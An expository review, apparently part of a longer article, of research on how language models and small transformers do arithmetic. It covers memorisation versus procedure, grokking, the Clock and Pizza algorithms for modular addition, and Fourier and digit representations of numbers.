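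### Three meanings of memorisation

People on both sides of this dispute have used "memorisation" for at least three things:

- **Whole sums.** The model has stored "478 + 356 = 834" and repeats it. This is what OpenAI searched for.
- **Single-digit sums.** The model has stored the 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 and uses them as building blocks.
- **Familiarity with particular numbers.** The model handles 24 better than 23 because it has met 24 more often. This is what Razeghi, Logan and colleagues measured, and it can affect any method of calculating.

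Suppose a model has never seen 478 + 356 but has memorised the single-digit sums, including 8 + 6 = 14, 7 + 5 = 12 and 4 + 3 = 7. If it writes down only the last digit of each, it gets 724, which is exactly the kind of error OpenAI described. To get 834, it also needs the carrying rule of column addition. It must write the 4 from 14 and add the carried 1 to 12 to get 13, then write the 3 and add the carried 1 to 7 to get 8.

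With this rule, 100 memorised facts are enough for all million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000, and for longer numbers too. The facts are easy to find in ordinary text. The difficult part is the rule, so evidence that a model has memorised single-digit sums leaves most of its ability unexplained. (*Modular Arithmetic*, a 2025 study whose subtitle is "Language Models Solve Math Digit by Digit", found digit-by-digit processing even in models that read a three-digit number as one token.)

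Familiarity can also affect single digits. In many real-world collections of numbers, small leading digits are more common than large ones, a pattern known as Benford's law. *Benford's Curse* (2025) describes seven numerical tasks designed so that every digit is equally common in the correct answers. Mistral-7B, an open model, still produced some digits more often than others. A bias like this could make some answers wrong even if the model's method were correct.

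### Tracing answers to training texts

In *Backtracking Mathematical Reasoning of Language Models to the Pretraining Data*, Razeghi, Ivison and colleagues (2023) took Pythia-2.8B, which had already been trained on the Pile, and trained it further on the Pile's school-style mathematics questions and answers. Accuracy rose from 4% to 44.5% on three-digit addition and from 62% to 89% on two-digit addition. Extra training on a random part of the Pile had almost no effect.

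The researchers had removed any test problem they found in the extra training data, so the model must have improved by training on other sums. That is hard to explain if it stores each sum separately. One weakness of this argument is that the model had already been trained once on the whole Pile, including the removed problems, and the extra training may have helped it retrieve some of them.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced models' answers back to training documents. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each document raised or lowered the probability of a given answer. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents from the models' training data. The questions included two-step problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, which the smaller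 model solved by writing out the steps.

For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of the questions with the smaller model). For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The data did contain the answer to at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, but in documents outside the top 500. Documents that helped with one problem also tended to help with others of the same type, and many of the influential ones worked through similar calculations with different numbers. The researchers conclude that the models had learned procedures rather than retrieved answers.

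This is good evidence about how the models lay out a solution, but weaker evidence about the arithmetic inside it. Most of the text that the method scores consists of words such as "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". And if a fact like 7 − 4 = 3 occurs in thousands of documents, removing any one of them should make little difference, so none would rank high even if the model had memorised the fact. Ruis and colleagues also considered whether the important documents were too rare to appear in their sample, which covered only a small part of the training data, but they thought this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

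Training a model from scratch avoids the sampling problem, because the researchers know everything in its training text. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) did this with a model of 152 million parameters. Half the training text came from the web and half was arithmetic, including single sums and worked problems that required multiplying and then adding. The test problems reversed the order, for example by adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3. The training text contained no problems of that kind, but the model solved all 200 in the test.

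The researchers then resumed training from a point where the model could solve only 17 of the 200 problems, this time leaving out some of the data. With a random portion removed, it reached 148. Removing the single sums lowered this to 126, and removing the worked examples lowered it to 0. So the model depended much more on examples of how to combine steps than on isolated facts, although the worked examples also taught it the format of the test. It succeeded only within the range of numbers in its training data.

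### Removing what a model has memorised

The best recent evidence for the memorisation view comes from an experiment on OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the model's weights, the parameters that connect its units, used to recite memorised passages. They estimated how strongly the loss, averaged over many texts, responds to changes along different directions in the weights. Directions that serve only a few texts affect this average less than directions shared by many kinds of text. They removed the low-effect directions from three layers.

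Before the edit, OLMo-2 could recite 99.9% of a set of passages from its training data word for word; afterwards, it could recite only 3.4%. Its scores on tests of logical reasoning were 95–106% of their earlier values, but its scores on tests heavy in arithmetic fell to 66–74%. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Arithmetic therefore depends on some of the same narrowly used directions as recitation. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the sums themselves, or that precise calculation may need specialised directions that little else uses. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. The same edit would probably damage an arithmetic component too, because most text contains no sums and the component would seldom be used.

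Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared the probabilities that Pythia models gave to answers with how often related phrases occurred together in the Pile. The two matched most closely for trivia questions. For mathematical word problems, they attributed the gains of larger models mainly to generalisation. But the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of those problems, so this comparison is weak evidence about how models get sums right.

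### How far memory alone can go

A model can answer two-digit sums from memory alone, because there are so few of them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a newer version of OpenAI's search, in which researchers looked for 98 different sums at each of three lengths. They found 76 of the two-digit sums, one of the four-digit sums and none of the six-digit sums. They searched only the post-training data, the smaller body of text that developers use to refine a model after its main training, so the full training data may contain more.

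A model may recall easy sums from memory but use a procedure for harder ones, as people do. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) proposes that a small model divides the work this way, recalling simple answers it has seen repeatedly. If so, perfect scores on two-digit addition may not be evidence of how the same model adds longer numbers.

It is uncertain whether GPT-3 recalled its answers to three-digit sums, because its training text was large enough to contain them. The evidence against recall is OpenAI's search of that text and the model's high score on subtraction.

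Memorisation is not a credible explanation for GPT-3's score on five-digit sums, even though that score was only 9.3%. GPT-3 would have had to store hundreds of millions of sums to reach it, and these would fill more than 1% of its training text. OpenAI found fewer than one in a hundred of the three-digit sums it searched for in that text.

Small networks trained only on addition are an even clearer case. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes training runs with 1 to 4 million examples, which is at most 0.04% of the possible five-digit sums. Networks of this kind can still add almost without error, so they must build most of their answers from smaller pieces and join those pieces in a way that also works for sums they have never seen.

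## How a rule can form during training

Small networks are the best place to study how a network learns to add numbers it has never seen together. Researchers can train them only on sums, save copies throughout training and inspect every parameter. Much of this work uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The sum of two numbers modulo 12 is the remainder when their ordinary sum is divided by 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2. Modulo 113, the only numbers are 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible addition problems.

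### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to complete tables of this kind. Each number was a single arbitrary token without digits, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. They trained one network on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. It got almost all the training examples right within 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters). On the other half, it improved very little for about 100,000 steps and needed nearly a million to get almost everything right.

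The researchers used the name grokking for sudden success on unseen examples long after the network has memorised the training examples. How long it takes depends heavily on the amount of data. For one table, when networks saw 25–30% of the entries, removing one percentage point of the table increased the training time they needed by 40–50%. Grokking does not always happen. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised the training examples in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

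### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned, a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the sums modulo 113, about 3,800 examples, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the examples). The network soon memorised these examples, and its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

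The finished network represents each number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It adds a and b in four steps.

1. The embedding, which gives each token its starting vector, stores a as cos wa and sin wa, and b as cos wb and sin wb.
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

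   sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. The output weights give every candidate answer c the score

   cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc,

   which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the scores.

The sum 8 + 7 modulo 10 is small enough to work by hand. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of 36°. Then 8 is at 288°, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951, and 7 is at 252°, with cosine −0.309 and sine −0.951. The first identity gives 0.309 × (−0.309) − (−0.951) × (−0.951) = −1, and the second gives 0. The angle with cosine −1 and sine 0 is 180°, which is the angle for 5. The score of each candidate c is −cos(36° × c), which is 1 for 5, 0.81 for 4 and 6, and −1 for 0. The rotation therefore gives the same ones digit as column addition but loses the carried 1, because 5 and 15 are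 at the same point on the circle.

One frequency is not enough in practice, because wrong answers can score very close to the maximum. The network modulo 113 used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this candidate scores about 1.4.

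The evidence for this account is unusually complete. The embedding contains six sizeable frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains most of the neuron's behaviour. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. These results only describe patterns, but Nanda and colleagues also tested the effect of removing frequencies from the scores. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much worse, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. The five frequencies are therefore both necessary and sufficient. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that five frequency components of the neurons' output were also enough to preserve the solution in new networks that add and subtract modulo a fixed number.

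### What happens before the jump

After identifying the five frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues looked for them in earlier copies. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track how far a mechanism has developed. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five are removed. Removing them should raise the loss sharply if the network relies on rotation, but hardly at all if it relies on memorised answers.

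| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

In the first phase, the network memorises answers. In the second, it gradually shifts from memorised answers to rotation, with no visible change in performance. Accuracy on new sums jumps in the third phase, when the network loses the memorised answers that had been interfering with it. The rule is largely in place before the jump, so the timing of a sharp rise in accuracy can be a poor guide to when the mechanism behind it formed.

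Researchers can use these measures to explain a jump but not to predict one. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to work out which frequencies to track, and Barez and colleagues note that this is typical of progress measures. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to tell in advance when the jump would come.

They explain the change from memorising to rotation by weight decay, a common training setting that keeps shrinking the parameters towards zero. Memorising more examples takes larger parameters, but a rule needs parameters of the same size however many examples it covers. With enough examples, the rule can reach a given loss with smaller parameters, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a substitute for it, their networks never grokked. Networks trained on 60% or more of the table generalised at once, and those trained on 20% or less still hadn't after 40,000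 epochs. According to Barez and colleagues, later researchers used a similar account, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and correctly predicted that a network could also "ungrok", or go back to memorising.

Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because Power and colleagues' million-step run didn't use it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace grokking to a mismatch between how the training loss and the test loss depend on the overall size of the parameters. They produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in the kind of table-completion task where Power and colleagues had found it. The long delay therefore seems to depend on how researchers train the network, not on anything special about arithmetic.

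A network can learn suddenly without first going through a memorising phase. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on ordinary five-digit addition, with new random sums at every step. It had almost no chance to memorise, and its loss on training sums and new sums fell together. The loss still fell in several distinct drops, as the network learned to calculate the individual digits of the answer. When they trained it on only 700 examples, it grokked.

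It is less clear why the loss drops suddenly even with unlimited data. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the parts of a circuit are useful only in combination. If so, improving any one part while all of them are rough barely lowers the loss, so training changes them slowly. As some parts improve, the others become more useful, and learning speeds up. This would explain how a sharp transition can happen without any change in how training works.

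### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues call the rotation method the Clock. They compared two almost identical one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 59 perfectly. One was standard, while the other's attention always gave every token the same weight. Both stored the numbers on circles, but only the standard one used the Clock.

The other network used a method they call the Pizza, which works with the point halfway between two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both give 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre towards 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4, only closer to the centre. 7 + 9 gives 4 as well, and its midpoint lies on the same line on the far side of the centre. In general the midpoint is

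cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum, so a network can find the answer by identifying that line. This requires only averages and absolute values, whereas the Clock has to multiply one number's values by the other's. MLP neurons can easily compute absolute values, and the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then gives the cosine of the full summed angle from the sine and cosine of half that angle.

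Unlike the Clock, the Pizza has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. On a clock face, 2 and 8 have the same midpoint as 3 and 9, although 2 + 8 is 10 and 3 + 9 is 12. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network handles these pairs by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

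This weakness helped the researchers tell the methods apart. When they left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4%, while the Clock network got 100%. When the researchers isolated a circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

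Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks in between the two, with varying amounts of ordinary attention. The usual method changed quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention before the change. All of these networks got every test sum right. Many others used neither method, and nobody has yet worked out what those networks do. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks stored the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers.

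Researchers can't tell how a network adds from its correct answers alone, even if they have a complete table of them. There are only 3,481 sums modulo 59, and every network that gets them all right gives the same answers, as a lookup table would. Differences in mechanism appear only when researchers look inside the networks or damage them. So two large language models with the same score on addition may add in different ways, and a mechanism found in one may be missing from the other.

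In *Small Models, Smarter Learning*, Hoover and colleagues (2025) found signs that some networks memorise where others calculate. They trained small transformers on nested expressions that used sums modulo 26, maximums, minimums and medians. Networks trained only on sums needed at least twice as many parameters to succeed as those also trained on other operations. The embeddings of the networks trained on a mix of operations put the numbers in order and separated odd from even, while those of the sum-only networks looked random.

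Both and colleagues suspect that the sum-only networks memorised the addition table. They tested this with a table of shuffled answers, which has no rule to find, and it was about as hard to learn as the real one. The evidence is indirect, because a network could have a method that leaves no visible pattern in the embeddings. A second experiment is more persuasive about size. A network too small to learn sums alone began learning them immediately after training on maximums and medians. The size at which addition appears therefore depends on what else a network has learned. This matters for language models because they learn addition alongside many other things.

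### Filling in the addition table

Unlike the numbers in ordinary addition, those in modular addition have no digits. Lee and colleagues studied ordinary addition, and accuracy in their experiments rose from 0 to 100% between 1,000 and 4,000 training examples. They draw their explanation of the jump from a problem called matrix completion.

Picture the addition table as a square grid, with the entry i + j in row i and column j. The grid has rank 2, which means that every row is a combination of the same two basic rows. One consequence is that every 3 × 3 block has a determinant of zero, so if eight of its entries are known, the ninth usually follows. For example, take rows 1, 2 and 4 and columns 1, 2 and 3, with one entry missing:

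| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **4** | 5 | 6 | x |

Setting the determinant, 7 − x, to zero gives x = 7 without adding 4 and 3. If only a few entries of a large grid are visible, most gaps have too few known entries around them to be filled. Once enough entries are visible, each filled gap helps to fill others, and the whole grid can soon be completed. The number of visible entries needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the grid's side, while the total number of entries grows with its square.

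Lee and colleagues compared a transformer learning two-digit addition with a simple matrix-completion algorithm, which fills in the missing entries of a table. The addition table has 10,000 entries, and both methods began to succeed almost perfectly at about 1,500 examples. This shows that accuracy can jump as the amount of data grows without any special component, because gradually adding examples can suddenly make the rest of the table recoverable.

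But the researchers also showed that the transformer was doing something different from matrix completion. If a number never appears in the training examples, its row is empty, and no matrix-completion method can fill it. The transformer could still add such numbers. With reversed answers, it remained almost perfect even when the researchers left 500 of the numbers below 1,000 out of training. The number of examples it needed is further evidence. A rank-2 grid with 1,000 rows and columns has 3,996 independent quantities, so recovering it from its rank alone takes at least that many entries, yet the transformer learned three-digit addition from about 2,500. It could do this because it processed numbers as digits, and the digits of an unseen number also occur in other numbers.

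The model did less well at applying what it had learned about a digit in one position to another position. When no training number had a 5 in the last position, accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%, even with reversed answers. Someone who knew the rule for addition would have no trouble, since 5 + 3 is 8 in any column.

The reversed order helps because the network can then work from right to left, as in column addition. It can also work out each carry from what it has just written. Two digits that sum to 8 or less never produce a carry, and two that sum to 10 or more always do. Only a sum of exactly 9 depends on earlier columns, and in that case the digit just written is 9 if there is no carry and 0 if there is a carry of 1. A network trained to write out the digit sums and carries as well needed only about 2,000 examples to become perfect, and one trained to write a fuller explanation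 of each step needed about 1,000.

How small can a network be and still learn this? Papailiopoulos, who worked on the study with Lee, runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test sums. By April 2026 the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and got every test sum right. The smallest with parameters set by hand had 10. There are about 10²⁰ possible pairs, so 62 parameters can't hold any useful share of the answers, and the network must be applying a rule. (Its designers helped by building in a circular arrangement for the digits, among other things.)

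Several entrants reported a sharp drop in accuracy below about 800 parameters, but better designs and training methods later allowed far smaller trained networks to add accurately. A size threshold for addition can therefore result from how a network is designed and trained rather than from the task itself.

### From small networks to language models

Much of this doesn't carry over directly to large language models. A modular table is finite, so a network can learn all of it, and the difference between bounded and unbounded arithmetic never arises. The training data in these experiments contain little or nothing besides calculations, and in the grokking experiments the network trains on the same ones thousands of times. Sums are a tiny part of a large language model's training text, and the model trains on most of that text only once or a few times.

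Ordinary addition contains modular addition. The last digit of a sum is a sum modulo 10, and for a model that reads numbers three digits at a time, each token of a long answer is a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 300 million parameters on addition alone, with numbers split in this way. On sums of up to nine digits, every run developed number representations that repeat with periods 2, 5 and 10. On sums up to 999, which fit in one token, the results depended on the training method and the random seed. Training repeated the same roughly 500,000 sums about 1,000 times, and of two runs that differed only in their seed, one grokked and the other never generalised.

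They also trained a model of the same size on 10 billion tokens of ordinary web text. It too developed repeating representations of numbers, but gradually, without a sudden change like the one in grokking. Its ability to add could still have improved suddenly, because this result concerns only how the model stored numbers.

*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* describes a small language model whose loss fell steeply early in training, as it learned the patterns of language. Its accuracy at arithmetic rose sharply only later, in the middle of training, so average loss on text was again a poor guide to when arithmetic would appear.

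In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared nine open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Using copies saved over up to the first trillion tokens of training, they recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each of 91 simple tasks. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders). Copying came first, then simple changes to words and finding facts in a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning came late. Models usually learned simpler tasks before the tasks that combined them.

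A consistent order suggests that the appearance of arithmetic is less arbitrary than the differences between random seeds might imply. It is weak evidence of how sharp the transition is, because any curve that rises far enough crosses a fixed accuracy, whether it jumps or climbs slowly. The saved copies were also about 20 billion tokens apart, and a model could learn a good deal of arithmetic in that interval.

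*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) uses ten saved copies of the language model OLMoE to look for delayed generalisation. Memorisation in a small network ends when the network gets every training example right. OLMoE has no such clear end point, so the researchers had to treat each text separately, counting it as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low. If arithmetic in a large model goes through the phases that Nanda and colleagues found, different sums may do so at different times, and an average over all sums could hide the jumps.

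## How a model stores a number

An arithmetic component, if a language model has one, receives its input as vectors from the residual stream. It can add 347 to another number only if those vectors encode the value or the digits of 347 in a form that later layers can use.

### From tokens to numbers

Current models split numbers in one of two ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, Alibaba's Qwen and the early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. *Benford's Curse* reports that Gemma 2 and Mistral also use one token per digit. Models with three-digit tokens, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, split longer numbers into groups of up to three digits.

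Tokens carry no numerical information of their own. In Llama 3's vocabulary, for example, 9 is entry 24 and 10 is entry 605 (Cacioli, 2026, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*). The model has to learn from text that 10 comes right after 9.

A model with single-digit tokens needs to learn only ten symbols, but it also has to work out place value. When it processes the 3 in 347, the later digits aren't available yet, so the 3 could stand for 3, 30 or 300. Attention heads have to combine the digits at a later position. With three-digit tokens, 347 is a single token, but the model has to learn the values of about a thousand tokens.

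Three-digit tokens also require a more precise answer. According to *Modular Arithmetic*, the model must produce an entire three-digit answer in one forward pass, whereas a model with single-digit tokens produces only one digit per pass. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), Llama-3-8B got about 99% of additions right when the answer was a single token between 200 and 999, so its vectors must be precise enough to distinguish each of these 800 answers from its neighbours.

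### A number as a set of angles

The networks that learned modular addition stored numbers as angles, and language models do something similar. A Fourier feature places a number on a circle of fixed period. If the period is T, the number n is at an angle of 360° × n/T, and the positions repeat after T steps. The number 17 looks like this:

| Period | Position of 17 | Angle | Other numbers at the same point | Angle between 17 and 18 |
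| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 180° | all odd numbers | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 22, ... | 72° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 7, 27, 37, ... | 36° |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 117, 217, ... | 3.6° |

The circle of period 100 gives every number below 100 its own place, but neighbours are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 2° is enough to turn 17 into 18. On the circle of period 10, neighbours are 36° apart, and the same mistake takes an error of more than 18°. 17 and 27 share a place on that circle, but they are 36° apart on the circle of period 100. The circle of period 100 therefore gives the number's approximate size, and the smaller circles determine which number in that range it is.

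Suppose the right answer is 17, and a model scores each candidate the way the modular-addition networks do, by adding up one cosine for each circle. Then 17 scores 4, while 18 scores 0.998 + 0.809 + 0.309 − 1, or about 1.1. The next-highest scores after 17 are 3.8, for 7 and 27, which differ from 17 only on the largest circle. A model that stores numbers this way should rarely be off by 1, and when it makes a mistake, it should often be off by 10.

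### Rough size and exact digits

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they had trained further on additions of numbers up to 260. It answered 99.7% of new sums correctly. Its number embeddings had strong Fourier features with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and so did the scores that its layers gave to possible answers. When the model added 15 and 93, for example, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, because 108 is even. Features with long periods raised the scores of answers of about the right size.

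To find out whether the model needed these features, the researchers removed either the long periods or the short ones from the outputs of its layers. They counted periods of up to about 10 as short. Accuracy fell to the following levels:

| Removed | From attention and MLPs | From attention only | From MLPs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long periods | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Short periods | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

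Without long periods in its MLPs, GPT-2-XL tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. It missed by less than 6 without short periods in attention. This is good causal evidence that the model used long periods for size and short ones for exact digits, at least after its extra training on sums.

The Fourier features came from pretraining, the initial training on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on the same sums, it developed no clear Fourier features and reached 94.4% accuracy, with frequent off-by-one errors. The smallest GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch, but it reached 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it pretrained number embeddings and kept them fixed while the rest of the network learned. A model can learn a good deal of addition without Fourier features, but it adds more accurately with them. Some of a model's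 apparent skill at addition may come from a good way of storing numbers that it acquired from ordinary text.

### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) started from models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers at a time, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With between four and eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. For example, 833 was more likely to become 633 or 823 than 834, whereas if the model stored each number as a quantity with some noise, most wrong answers should be close to the right one.

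They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. A model that compared the numbers by overall size should be much more accurate on 121 and 921 than on 121 and 122.

Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit, which maps the number's vector to one of ten positions on a circle. On numbers up to 2,000 that were left out of training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Mistral's tokeniser puts one digit in each token and Llama 3's puts up to three, so the tokeniser alone can't explain the result. When they wrote the numbers in other bases, the probes mostly failed, with base 5 a partial exception at around 70%. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle with 2,000 positions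 was right about 1% of the time at best. Levy and Geva conclude that the models store digits rather than values, although they allow that other representations may exist alongside the digits.

### Circles and a line

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a different structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They model the vector for a number a as a fixed matrix applied to nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of its angle on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. One circle combined with a line traces a helix, like a spiral staircase, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. (In their Clock algorithm, the model adds by turning these helices.)

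The line stores size directly, but it is too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be perfect). But when they simulated addition along this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums with answers below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. GPT-J's mistakes match the cosine scores for 17 well. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46% were 10 too small and 28% were 10 too large.

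The helix describes numbers below 100 and may not extend much further. The strongest single direction in GPT-J's number vectors breaks sharply at 100, which suggests the model stores three-digit numbers differently. The researchers chose the period of 100 partly because people count in tens.

### Why different models use the same periods

Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and in word vectors made before transformers existed. They found the same peaks in a count of how often each number appears in the training text. Round numbers are more common than their neighbours, and this alone creates a repeating pattern.

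A peak is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about digits. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text, then used linear probes to read the last digit of each number from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. The LSTM scored about 0, even though its peak at period 10 was larger.

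They prove that a pattern repeating every 10 numbers can be equally strong whether or not a linear probe can read the last digit. In an example like theirs, a network stores every number below 1,000 as a single value, 5 times its last digit plus B times the rest of the number. Then 17 is stored as 35 + B, and 247 as 35 + 24B. The repeating pattern has the same strength whatever B is. If B is 0.03, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, where a probe can easily pick them out. If B is 100, they are at 35, 135, 235 and so on, mixed in with the other numbers, and no linear probe can get the last digit right more than 10.9% of the time.

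To see what the transformer had learned from, the researchers trained new copies on altered versions of the text. The peaks were nearly the same each time, but the scores for reading the last digit were very different:

| Training text | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most 64 tokens visible at a time | 72.0 |
| No two numbers visible together | 45.0 |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
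| Numbers drawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

So the usable structure comes from learning which words and other numbers each number occurs with. Models converge because they learn from similar text, written in the same decimal system. The periods depend on the number base. When Fu and colleagues trained networks to add in base 15, the probes could recover remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead.

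GPT-2-XL developed no Fourier features when it learned addition from scratch, possibly because each number was a single token. Fu and colleagues found that training on sums doesn't reliably produce these features when numbers are single tokens.

### Value or digits?

Later probing results seem to contradict Levy and Geva's. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) read exact values from the embeddings of almost every model they tested, with near-perfect accuracy. The models came from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. The probe was tested on numbers absent from its training data, and it failed completely, as expected, when the researchers shuffled the embeddings.

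*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended this to the layers inside six models and to numbers in ordinary sentences. The probes were more than 90% accurate in most cases, and the weakest results were mainly in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer also worked well on others.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the probes tested for different representations. Levy and Geva's failed probe used one circle with 2,000 positions, which puts neighbouring numbers only 0.18° apart, while the successful probes combine waves of many periods. The failure is evidence against storage on a single large circle, but not against storage across several circles.

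The two accounts are equivalent for the units digit, because a circle for that digit is a Fourier feature of period 10, but they differ for the tens. If a model stores the tens digit itself on a circle, the numbers 10 to 19 all sit at 36° and 20 jumps to 72°. If it uses a circle of period 100, the position moves gradually from 36° at 10 to 68.4° at 19 and 72° at 20.

A probe for the tens digit would work in both cases. If it turns the smooth circle back by 16.2°, the numbers 10 to 19 lie between 19.8° and 52.2°, closer to 36°, the position of the digit 1, than to the position of any other digit. A working probe therefore does not prove that the model stores the tens digit separately. If the digits do come from smooth circles, the probes' errors should cluster at boundaries such as the one between 19 and 20, where the margin is small.

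Models probably don't store a number by its value alone, because its written form also affects its vector. Cacioli measured the distances between number vectors in six models and found that they roughly followed the difference between the numbers' logarithms, so 5 and 10 were about as far apart as 10 and 20. But there was an extra gap between 9 and 10 and a more pronounced one between 99 and 100, where the number of digits increases. There was no comparable gap at 15 or 150. Llama 3 showed the extra gaps even though all these numbers are single tokens in its vocabulary. The vector most likely holds a number's approximate size, its remainders and how many digits it has.

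### What the model uses

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles by changing them. With the prompt "375 + 0 =", half a turn of the tens circle should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. They did this for each digit of the numbers below 1,000. The answer was exactly as intended only 10–15% of the time, and close to it about half the time. A random change would have succeeded 0.1% of the time, so the circles do matter, but the model must also get the number from somewhere else. (Half a turn of a smooth circle of period 100 would also turn 375 into 325, so this experiment can't settle how the tens are stored.)

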